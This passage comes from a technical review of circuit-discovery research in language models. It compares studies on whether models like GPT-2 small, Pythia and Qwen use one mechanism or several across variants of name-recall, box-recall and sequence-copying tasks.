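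4. Two induction heads and S-inhibition head 8.6 depend on this result. Head 8.6 also divides its attention about equally in the full model, but in the circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary".
5. The name movers receive a clear signal to avoid "John", so they copy "Mary".

The second mention of the giver is always the wrong answer, and the test kept only the paths from that word. This in effect turned a sentence with two repeated names back into a sentence with one. Miller and colleagues, who also examined the original circuit, found that seemingly minor choices about how to disable the rest of a model can change faithfulness scores a lot. They argued that these choices partly determine which task the circuit has to perform, and Nainani and colleagues' result is a clear example.

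*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that a perfect circuit has a faithfulness score of exactly 1, so a score of 2.586 does not indicate success. It would still pass the usual threshold, since Rai and colleagues note that researchers generally accept a circuit once its faithfulness reaches about 0.8. It would also pass their own transfer test, which counts only a shortfall as a failure. GPT-2 small performs worse when the recipient's name occurs more than once, and a circuit that doesn't must lack whatever lowers the model's performance.

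Nainani and colleagues found much of what was missing by restoring paths from one word at a time. They came closest to the model's behavior when they added the paths from the repeated "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads. Each repetition required 10 more edges than the original 110, so the circuit for two mentions has 120 edges and the circuit for three has 130. Their overlap with the original is 92 and 85 percent, and all three circuits have the same 26 heads. The new circuits' faithfulness is about 0.77 and 0.79, and their performance now declines along with the model's.

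Some of this reuse follows from the method, since Nainani and colleagues built the new circuits by adding to the old one. But they also repeated the path patching on the new sentences, and the same name mover and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects. No other head had enough direct effect on the output to count as a new name mover. There is good evidence that GPT-2 small uses the same heads whether the recipient's name appears once or several times, but weaker evidence about how it picks the right name when both names are repeated. Two of the S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the giver even in the full model, which helps explain why the model is usually right, but Nainani and colleagues left the details to later work.

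### A circuit for every prompt

Both studies averaged over many sentences, which assumes that all of them share one mechanism. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoided this by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. They combined 15 wordings with two name orders and wrote 100 sentences for each combination, 3,000 in all. They then ran the sentences through GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M (similar in size and design) and the larger Gemma-2 2B, and traced every sentence that a model completed correctly.

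Their method looks for the causes of attention. When a head works at one token, it gives every token up to and including that one a score. In the simplest case,

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

Here x_d is the residual stream at the destination, the token where the head is working, and x_s is the residual stream at a possible source of information. Ω is a matrix derived from the head's learned weights. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, so raising the weight of one source lowers the others.

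This score can be broken down in two ways. The residual stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, and a standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the matrix into a sum of simple parts:

Ω = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part pairs a direction u that affects the score at the destination with a direction v that affects it at the source, and σ is the strength of the pairing. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs, so the score is a sum of many small contributions, each from one earlier component along one direction. Franco and colleagues use the term "signal" for what a component writes along such a direction.

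The tracing starts with the components that directly affect the score of the correct name. If one of them is an attention head, the method takes a token that the head attends to at least 2.5 times as much as it would if it spread its attention evenly. It uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal contributes to that attention weight, then deletes signals, starting with the largest contribution, until the weight falls below the threshold. The deleted signals become edges of the circuit. The method then repeats the search for the heads that sent them, continuing back to the input. It requires only one ordinary run of the model, with no partner prompt, but it explains where heads attend and not how an MLP block computes its output.

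Franco and colleagues measured the distance between two circuits as 1 minus their overlap and grouped the most similar circuits. In GPT-2 small, the main division was between circuits for sentences that name the recipient first and circuits for sentences that name the giver first. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording, with little sign of a division by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, they grouped only weakly by wording or name order.

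The groups are looser than this may suggest. Franco and colleagues also report the average distance between circuits from the same group, divided by the average distance between all circuits of that model. A value of 1 means that the members of a group are no more alike than any two prompts:

| Model | Sentences with the same name order | Sentences with the same wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.96–0.98 | 0.85–0.99 |
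| Pythia-160M | 0.98–0.99 | 0.78–0.92 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.98–1.00 | 0.94–0.99 |

In GPT-2 small, the circuits for two sentences with the same name order are only 2 to 4 percent closer to each other than average. So most of the variation is between sentences with the same name order. Some of it may come from the particular names and objects, and some from noise in the tracing.

To find out what separates the two groups in GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues took the most typical circuit from each and compared the signals reaching each head. Induction head 5.9 received nearly the same signals in both. In other cases, similar signals reached different heads in the two circuits. Name mover head 9.9 copied the recipient's name in both circuits, but the signals reaching it were very different and pointed in partly opposite directions.

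They then had a language model describe the signals in words. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the end of the sentence, and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. This mechanism can't work when the recipient comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In that sentence, the signals marking "Justin" have vaguer descriptions, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

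If the descriptions are right, GPT-2 small has two ways of picking out the recipient, one for each name order. But the descriptions are rough. When another model used them to tell a signal's strongest examples from random ones, its median accuracy was 0.70 for GPT-2 small's signals, and 63 percent of those signals passed a statistical test for having a meaningful description.

The signals may also differ for a simpler reason. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the giver's first mention. That position changes with the name order, so the signal has to change too, even if the procedure is the same. Determining whether the model uses one procedure with different contents or two procedures would require an intervention, such as replacing the signals for one name order with those for the other and checking whether head 9.9 switches to the other name.

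### Whether the two studies conflict

Nainani and colleagues found that the model reuses every head, and Franco and colleagues found that there is no single circuit. These findings are compatible because the studies changed different things. Nainani and colleagues repeated the recipient's name and averaged over both name orders, while Franco and colleagues varied the order and the wording but never repeated the recipient's name.

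The two studies also described circuits at different levels of detail. Nainani and colleagues compared heads and edges. Franco and colleagues compared components, then edges, then edges together with the signals they carry. When they compared components alone, the circuits for different formats looked much alike, which agrees with the full reuse of heads in the earlier study. The groups were more distinct with edges and most distinct with signals. A more detailed description allows more differences, but the added detail alone would not make those differences follow name order in one model and wording in another.

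Nainani and colleagues' own data hint at the division by name order. For sentences that mention both people twice, GPT-2 small's logit difference was 2.83 when the recipient came first and 1.20 when the giver did. They linked this difference to previous token head 2.2, which gives about twice as much attention to whichever name comes first as to the other. The overall figure of about 2.1 is roughly halfway between the two, so it describes neither order well.

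Full reuse of heads would be better evidence of a single mechanism if heads were specific to one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for 1,000 individual examples of each of six tasks, including this one, in newer models. Parts that appear in at least half of the examples made up a median of 88.6 percent of each example's circuit when circuits consisted of heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9 percent when they consisted of single neurons. But the heads and MLP blocks were largely the same for every task. Disabling another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as disabling the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Many of the shared parts were MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left out of their circuit, so the result may apply less strongly to the 26 heads.

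Li and Subramani also show that comparing circuits found by different methods is risky. Two methods of scoring components produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of only 0.23, while one of those methods produced circuits for different tasks with an average overlap of 0.56. The two studies of this task used path patching and signal tracing, which differ from each other even more than those scoring methods do. A mismatch between their circuits would therefore not by itself show that the model had changed its mechanism, but comparisons within each study are more reliable.

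Changing the order of the names comes closer to meeting Polger and Shapiro's conditions for multiple realization than repeating the recipient does. GPT-2 small almost always completes the ordinary sentences correctly, so it must do well with both orders, and the signals that differ between them help determine which name it outputs. Repeating the recipient lowers the model's performance, and the only known change in the circuit is some additional input to the same heads. Other format changes may matter more, since Rai and colleagues found variants of this task whose circuits did not transfer in either direction.

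For these formats, it is fair to call the 26 heads in GPT-2 small "the circuit for this task." A description of the edges must also specify how often the recipient's name appears, and a description of the signals must specify at least which name comes first. These findings may not hold for another model, even one as similar as Pythia-160M, where wording matters more than name order. Franco and colleagues suggest reporting one typical circuit for each group of prompts. That is harder for Gemma-2 2B, because researchers can't use name order or wording to identify which prompts belong together.

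## Case: recalling what is in which box

The evidence for two procedures in the sentence task rested on rough verbal descriptions of signals. The evidence is firmer for a task in which a model reads a list and recalls one entry. For example, a prompt might put the key in box D and the rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the", which the model should complete with "key". Researchers call this entity binding because the model has to link each item to its box.

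*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that a model gives an item and its box the same abstract tag, then answers by looking for the matching tag. According to the review in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), later studies found that the first item and its box get the first tag, the second pair gets the second, and so on, which would mean the model recalls things by their position in the list.

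### Retrieval by position and by content

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that position is only one of three ways in which models retrieve the answer:

- The positional mechanism uses the place in the list. Box D came first, so the model retrieves the first item.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. The model looks for an entry that it has labeled with "D".
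- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer. When the model reads "D" in the list, it stores a pointer to "key" there. When the question mentions box D, the model picks up the pointer and follows it back to "key".

The lexical and reflexive mechanisms both depend on content instead of position. Word order determines which one can work, because a transformer processes each token using only the tokens before it. In "The key is in box D", the model processes "key" before "D", so it can't label "key" with "D". A question about the contents of box D therefore needs the reflexive mechanism's pointer. The lexical mechanism can answer "Which box is the key in?", because "D" comes after "key" and the model can label "D" with "key".

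On an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with activation patching, using pairs of prompts that list the same items and boxes in different combinations. One pair looks like this:

| Place in the prompt | Original prompt | Partner prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First | Bottle in box C | Bottle in box Q |
| Second | Pen in box A | Ball in box A |
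| Third | Ball in box Q | Pen in box C |
| Fourth | Rock in box N | Rock in box N |
| Question | Which box holds the rock? | Which box holds the pen? |

They ran the original prompt but replaced the residual stream at its last token with the one from the partner prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The model's new answer shows which information it was using:

| Answer after the swap | Mechanism | Reason |
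|---|---|---|
| Q | Positional | The pen is third in the partner prompt, and the third box in the original is Q |
| A | Lexical | The partner prompt asks about the pen, which is in box A in the original |
| C | Reflexive | The partner prompt's answer is C, and the pointer leads to C in the original |
| N | None | The swap had no effect |

The swap could also have produced "C" by carrying over the finished answer rather than a pointer. To rule this out, the researchers used partner prompts whose answer did not occur in the original prompt. After the swap, the model did not give that answer, but it did when they made the same swap one layer later. The earlier layer therefore held a pointer, which could not produce the answer without a matching word in the original prompt.

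### How the balance shifts along the list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The models relied almost entirely on position for the first and last entries in a list of 20. In the middle of the list, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20 percent of Gemma-2 2B's answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more. Many of the remaining answers were entries close to the right position, as if the positional signal were only approximate. The other models showed the same pattern.

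Position became less reliable for entries in the middle as lists got longer. This was mainly because of the number of entries rather than the length of the text, since padding short lists with filler sentences to the length of a 20-entry list made little difference.

The researchers summarized the balance in a formula for the score that the model gives to each entry i:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ) + w_lex × [i = l] + w_ref × [i = r]

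The entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate are p, l and r. N is a bell curve centered on p, so entries near p also get some credit, and its width σ is greatest for positions in the middle. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights for the two content signals also depend on the position in the list. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions for one task in Gemma-2 2B scored 0.95. A version that always chose the entry at position p scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all entries as equally likely.

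Whether this is one mechanism or three depends on how detailed the description is. At a coarse level, the model always adds up the same three signals, but at a finer level, it finds the first item mainly by its position and a middle item mainly by a pointer. The finer description comes close to meeting Polger and Shapiro's conditions, because the model performs almost equally well wherever the item is in the list. In tests by Rai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right on 96, 98 and 99 percent of prompts that asked for the first, fourth and seventh of eight items.

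The balance also differs between models. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the swaps on 22 models. Among the answers that followed one of the three mechanisms, the positional share ranged from 65 percent in Qwen2.5 72B to 22 percent in Gemma-4 2B. It was the largest of the three in all 13 models that encode token positions the same way in every layer, and in none of the nine that vary the encoding between layers.

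Those models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that other researchers had trained identically except for their attention layers. One model had no position encoding in the layers that can attend to the whole text. Its ratio of positional to content-based answers was 0.14, compared with 0.30 for the standard design. It was worse than the standard design at picking one of four similar keys (57 percent correct versus 85) but better at returning several values stored under one key (a score of 81 percent versus 35). So two models that can both recall an entry from a list may perform very differently on harder versions of the task, depending on which mechanism they favor.

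These results come mostly from short, repetitive sentences. The pattern held when Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the wording or added moderate amounts of filler, but the lexical mechanism weakened as they added more. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) notes that it is still unknown whether the same mechanisms work in longer passages, where each person or thing has several relations to track.

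### Circuits for 32 variants of four tasks

Rai and colleagues used transfer tests, which, unlike the swaps, don't require a researcher to know in advance which mechanisms to look for. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: 17 of the box task, seven of naming the recipient, five of addition and three of continuing a repeated sequence. Some variants changed the wording, the labels or the position of the answer. Others changed more than the format by making the task harder, for example by adding more boxes.

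The researchers used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and left out tasks that a model performed poorly on. For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts, keeping 5 percent of the model's edges, and tested it on 200 other prompts. They compared only variants that differed in one respect, which gave 136 pairs, counting each model separately.

To test transfer from variant i to variant j, they calculated how far the circuit from i falls short of j's own circuit on j's prompts:

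shortfall(i → j) = f(circuit j on prompts j) − f(circuit i on prompts j)

They counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than the variation they would expect from the choice of test prompts.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling what is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Naming the recipient | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
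| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

About three-quarters of the pairs come from the box task, so the totals are weak evidence about tasks in general. Every sequence pair transferred both ways, so a change in the prompts doesn't always matter.

Rai and colleagues regard the seven failures in both directions as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Three arose when they replaced names with labels such as "Person X" in the recipient task, one in each model. A fourth also involved the recipient task, and the other three involved circuits for the last of eight boxes and an earlier one. Some of these failures are large, but in Qwen2.5-7B the eighth-item circuit fell short on fourth-item prompts by 5.9 percentage points, just over the threshold of 5.3. Such a narrow failure is weak evidence because the threshold does not account for chance variation in the prompts used to find the circuits.

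Measuring overlap would not have identified these seven pairs. Their median overlap was 0.45, compared with 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Even two circuits found from separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58. The circuits for adding two numbers and adding three numbers overlapped by 0.36, less than most of the seven pairs, yet each worked as well on the other task's prompts as that task's own circuit did.

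### The first item and the eighth

The largest gap that Rai and colleagues highlight is in Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts list eight items, from "The fan is in box E" to "the egg is in box V", and end by asking about either the first box or the last. The faithfulness scores were:

| Circuit found on | Tested on first-item prompts | Tested on eighth-item prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First-item prompts | 0.80 | 0.27 |
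| Eighth-item prompts | 1.22 | 0.93 |

Rai and colleagues write that the first-item circuit drops from 0.93 to 0.27, but their full results show that 0.93 is the eighth-item circuit's score on its own prompts. The first-item circuit drops from 0.80 on its own prompts to 0.27 on eighth-item prompts, where it scores 0.66 lower than the eighth-item circuit. On first-item prompts, the eighth-item circuit scores 1.22, which exceeds a perfect score of 1 by about as much as the first-item circuit's 0.80 falls short of it.

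Rai and colleagues offer two possible explanations for one-way transfer. The mechanism for the eighth item may include everything needed for the first item, plus something more. Or the two items may have different mechanisms that share some parts, and the shared parts happen to be enough for transfer in one direction.

If the first reading is right, the eighth-item circuit should contain most of the first-item circuit. But the overlap is 0.41, which means that 42 percent of the first-item circuit's edges are missing from the eighth-item circuit. This is some evidence against the first reading, although the missing edges may matter little. A better test would be to keep only the shared edges and see whether the model still recalls the first item.

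One-way transfer can also happen because one of the circuits is poor. When Rai and colleagues replaced the commas between two boxes with periods, the period circuit in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.53 on comma prompts, compared with 1.10 for the comma circuit. But the period circuit also scored only 0.45 on period prompts, where the comma circuit scored 1.07. The circuit search probably missed edges that the model uses for both formats, so not all of the 86 one-way pairs are cases of two mechanisms.

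How much the model relies on position rather than content doesn't explain the gap between the first and eighth items either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely on position at both ends of a list, so one would expect the first and last items to have similar circuits and the middle ones to differ. Yet the first-item circuit scored between 0.68 and 0.89 on the second to seventh items and failed badly only on the eighth. Perhaps the model uses different components to identify "first" and "last", even though both are positions, but neither study tested this.

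### One circuit from two tasks

If a model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, a circuit found from all the prompts together can hide the difference. Rai and colleagues' circuit from an equal mixture of addition and box prompts, described earlier, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, although neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. Of its edges, 98 percent were in at least one of the single-task circuits. The method had combined parts of those two circuits rather than finding a process common to both tasks.

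High faithfulness can't rule this out, because it shows only that a circuit is sufficient to produce the right answers, not that any single prompt needs the whole circuit. On an addition prompt, the addition edges can produce the answer with little contribution from the box edges, and the reverse can happen on a box prompt. The average score is still high.

In GPT-2 small, the circuit for continuing a sequence scored −0.47 on naming the recipient, but a circuit found from an equal mixture of prompts for the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. The mixture can also be uneven. Once recipient prompts made up 30 percent of the data, the mixed circuit did 88 percent as well on them as a circuit found from those prompts alone.

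The effect doesn't appear in every mixture. When Rai and colleagues used plain attribution patching, without integrated gradients, their circuit from a mix of addition and box prompts scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes. They say that mechanisms can merge without lowering faithfulness, but they don't claim that this always happens.

### Grouping prompts before looking for circuits

Their remedy is to sort the prompts first and then find a separate circuit for each group:

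1. Score every edge for each prompt separately, without averaging.
2. For each prompt, keep the highest-scoring edges that together account for 99 percent of the total score, and record only which edges these are.
3. Compress each record to 20 numbers and use a standard clustering method to group prompts with similar records.
4. Run the usual circuit search on each group.

Franco and colleagues also grouped prompts, but only after tracing a complete circuit for each one. Rai and colleagues' approach can use any existing search method because it changes only which prompts the search uses.

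The researchers gave the grouping method unlabeled mixtures of two tasks for GPT-2 small, three for Qwen2.5-7B and four for Llama-3.1-8B, and every group it formed contained prompts from a single task. In GPT-2 small, each group's circuit worked on prompts from its own task and scored near zero on almost all the others. When the researchers divided the same prompts at random, every group contained both tasks and every circuit worked on both.

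Variants of one task were harder to separate. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, all the recipient prompts and 87 to 99 percent of the box prompts landed in groups dominated by their own variant, compared with 50 percent by chance. The groups' circuits differed clearly between variants in four of the seven pairs and less clearly in a fifth. With random groups, the circuits differed between variants in two of the seven pairs. For pairs that had transferred in one or both directions, the method did not consistently do better than random grouping.

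In these within-task tests, the researchers also set the number of groups in advance. When the method determined the number automatically, it typically formed about ten groups where there were only two or three variants. Someone examining a new dataset would not know the right number.

Rai and colleagues therefore treat the idea that prompts in a group share a mechanism as a hypothesis that still needs testing. In their own results for Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the method perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, although the circuit for either kind of sum worked equally well for both.

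## Case: copying a repeated sequence

The addition circuits of Rai and colleagues looked different but were interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the same mismatch in a simple copying task. Their circuits differed from one set of prompts to the next, but almost every test suggested that the model was copying the same way each time. They call this "phantom specialization".

### Copying common and rare words

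Given A B C D … A B C, a model should continue with D, because D followed A B C earlier. The letters stand for random words, so the words' meanings don't help predict D. Each prompt has five words, the answer, ten filler words, and then the first five words again.

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept this layout fixed and changed only how common the words were. They sorted words by frequency in the models' training text into four bands of 703 words each, with the same mix of word lengths in each band. A fifth condition, the control, drew from all four bands in proportion to frequency. This change is milder than switching from digits to words, but there was reason to expect an effect because earlier research had found that models copy rare words less reliably.

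The study used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The four larger models copied correctly at least 92.9 percent of the time in every band, so accuracy can't explain much of the difference between their circuits. The smallest copied correctly only 30 to 67 percent of the time, which makes its results harder to interpret.

The circuits came from ACDC, a method that starts with the whole network and tries removing edges one at a time. It replaces an edge's signal with the signal from a corrupt prompt, which here has random words in place of the five repeated words. If the model's output barely changes, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Three runs for each condition in each model, each with new words, produced 75 circuits.

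At first sight the circuits looked specialized. In Pythia-1.4B, those for the rarest band contained 3.2 percent of the model's edges and those for the most common band 2.5 percent. In a typical round of extraction, only 27 percent of the edges appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. But two circuits from the same band differed almost as much as two from different bands, and circuits worked nearly as well on other conditions as on their own:

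| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

The overlap of 0.366 in Pythia-1.4B is lower than the median for the box and recipient circuits that failed to transfer in either direction.

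The small advantage on a circuit's own condition may come from the way the researchers disabled edges, but their tests do not quite settle this. When they used zeros instead of activations from corrupt prompts, the advantage shrank to 1.2 points or less, although the three largest models could then barely do the task. When they used averages, the advantage was larger, at 5 to 7 points in those three models, but not statistically significant.

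### What the differing edges do

To test the differing edges directly, the researchers began with a strict core of edges found in all five conditions. They added edges from one condition's circuit and compared the gain in accuracy there with the gain elsewhere:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

A value of 1 means the edges help equally on every condition, and a value near 0 means they are specialized to their own condition. The value was between 0.93 and 0.97 in the four larger models and 0.81 in the smallest. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point.

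Bayat Makou and colleagues define the added edges as those unique to one condition. But the gains equal the whole gap between the strict core and the complete circuits, so the added edges seem to include every edge outside the core, even those that several conditions share. If so, the test repeats the comparison in the table and reveals little about the unique edges.

Leaving out the edges unique to one condition gives better evidence. In the four larger models, a looser core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 percent of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit, so the unique edges add almost nothing. About 87 to 93 percent of them also appeared in only one of the three extractions for their condition, as expected of noise.

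The strict core contains a well-known copying mechanism that uses two types of head also found in the recipient circuit. Previous token heads record at D that C came before it. At the second C, induction heads use that record to find D and copy it. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attended to the answer in this way belonged to the strict core.

Repeated extractions from one band show how much of the variation comes from the search itself. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges appeared in all three extractions. Yet each circuit was 99 to 102 percent as accurate on the words used for another extraction as on its own. This is probably because the model has spare routes. If two routes can each carry a signal, removing one has little effect, but the other then becomes essential. A tiny difference between prompts can determine which one ACDC removes first. The researchers compare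 this to degeneracy in biology, but acknowledge they have not shown that the intact model maintains several independent routes.

They also swapped the residual stream at the last word between prompts. In the four larger models, the model then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94 percent of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because the swaps worked best late in the network (at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, for example), when the state may already contain the finished answer. Two different mechanisms that encode their answers in the same form would produce the same result.

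Word frequency does make some difference. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 percent on the more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7 percent on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. The models' answers also stabilized later for rare words, after 78 to 90 percent of the layers, compared with 61 to 72 percent for common words. The cause of the delay is unknown, and the delay alone does not show that the models use a different mechanism for rare words.

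### How lenient scoring hides differences

These comparisons disable every connection outside the circuit. Most studies are more lenient and keep all the outgoing connections of any component with at least one connection in the circuit, including those the search excluded.

In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core was right about 12 percent of the time with only its own edges, but about 97 percent of the time under lenient scoring, which includes all the connections of its components. Lenient scoring therefore inflated its accuracy by 85 points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model.

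An incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly perfect. Lenient scoring also hides differences between circuits. It restores every connection, so two circuits with the same components but different edges become almost identical.

### A control with two known mechanisms

A finding of no difference is informative only if the tests could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue, the model had to either copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the last token, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorized table.

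Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads in the last three of the four layers damaged copying but not the table, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. So the researchers knew, before looking for circuits, that the rules used different mechanisms.

Their tests detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, and a transfer efficiency of −0.06.

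This control shows that the tests can detect a large difference. The two rules require different answers and rely on different kinds of component, so they are more like two separate tasks than two ways of doing the same task. The tests might still miss two subtly different ways of copying. The researchers acknowledge that their control is artificial and may not represent competing mechanisms in ordinary language models.

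The paper states other limits. ACDC keeps or removes an edge for the whole prompt, so it can't show whether two bands use the same edge at different positions. It also can't detect different features inside one component. All the models belong to one family, and the transfer test could miss an advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

### Shorter sequences and verb agreement

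Removing the ten filler words is closer to a change of format. In Pythia-160M, the circuits for short and standard prompts had an overlap of 0.54, and the transfer efficiency was 0.97.

The researchers also ran a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, in which the model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject even though a noun of the opposite number was closer to the verb. Circuits from different bands again had different edges, but the transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the accuracy in every model. Rare words did not consistently have larger circuits in this task, and in four of the five models, circuits transferred better from common to rare words than from rare to common. The uneven transfer in the copying task is therefore unlikely to reflect a general difference between rare and common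 words.

These results concern word frequency. Finlayson and colleagues found two patterns in verb agreement when they varied the distance between subject and verb, which may matter more than frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Mahaut and Franzon, in which models produced similar-looking repetition through qualitatively different computations.

### When several explanations fit one network

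Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained a network to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

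They found 85 circuits that gave the right output for every input. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

One of their examples, from another network trained on XOR, shows how this happens. A neuron in the first layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1 and least active when both are. Interpreting it as a gate requires a cut-off, above which its activation counts as 1:

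| Inputs | Activation | Cut-off at −0.003 | Cut-off at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | High | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | Medium | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | | "Not both are 1" | "Neither is 1" |

The neuron beside it behaves in the same way. XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so the first neuron could compute "not both" and its neighbor "neither", or the reverse. Both explanations fit the activations on all four inputs. The later neurons allow further choices, so this circuit has 24 possible explanations in total.

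Some of this freedom comes from treating a neuron with three activation levels as a gate with two values. The description "tracks how many inputs are 1" would cover both interpretations. Interventions did not single out one interpretation either. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR and checked whether swapping activations between inputs changed the output as each formula predicts, and four formulas passed perfectly.

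When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to learn several gates at once had fewer interpretations. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may differ from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why.

Separately trained networks can also differ in ways that are harder to attribute to interpretation. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares 30 recurrent networks that track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. All were 100 percent accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Comparing these networks is more like Putnam's comparison of species than like comparing how one model handles two formats.

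In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for alternative mechanisms within ordinary language models. The questions took two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their values from a question that asked only for the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer (such as "Simba") above the final one ("Scar"). In 17 of those 28, two non-overlapping sets of neurons could each cause the change. Such pairs were much more common when the model had low confidence in its original answer. Shifting a model toward another answer is easier than producing the right one, so these sets are not complete alternative mechanisms.

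### How much the search settings matter

If many circuits fit, the researcher's choices help determine which one the search returns. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their search with attribution patching and integrated gradients, as Rai and colleagues did. The new circuits had an overlap of only 0.28 to 0.60 with ACDC circuits of the same size. In the four larger models, the new circuits copied correctly only 2 to 15 percent of the time, so the two methods' circuits were not equally good.

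*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven such choices for the recipient task in GPT-2 small, using only settings from published software. Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between these circuits was 0.04. About 48 percent of the circuits placed the behavior mainly in early layers and 44 percent in late layers. Holding the performance measure fixed reduced the disagreement between circuits more than fixing any other choice, while holding the prompt wording fixed barely reduced it.

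Mahale disputes that such circuits are interchangeable, because the similarity in how they functioned was barely above chance. But a third of those circuits had only ten edges, probably too few to reproduce most of the behavior. In the four larger Pythia models, every copying circuit kept at least 80 percent of the model's accuracy. Good circuits for the same task may well be interchangeable, even if poor ones are not.

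### Shared parts with different roles

A model can also use the same part for different jobs. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) gave models three facts about which arrows connect points A, B and C. In one task, the models had to say whether arrows lead from A to B and from B to C. In the other, they had to say whether an arrow leads directly from A to C. The facts were the same in both tasks, but one attention head's effect on later heads changed with the question. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, its effect on one later head more than doubled, and its effect on another changed from negative to slightly positive.

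In another experiment, the researchers gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B a written instruction to answer about fact 1, but altered an early activation so that the models answered about fact 2. Two later heads also switched to fact 2. In Gemma, the share of the head's response that depended on fact 2 rose by 79 percentage points for one head and 97 for the other.

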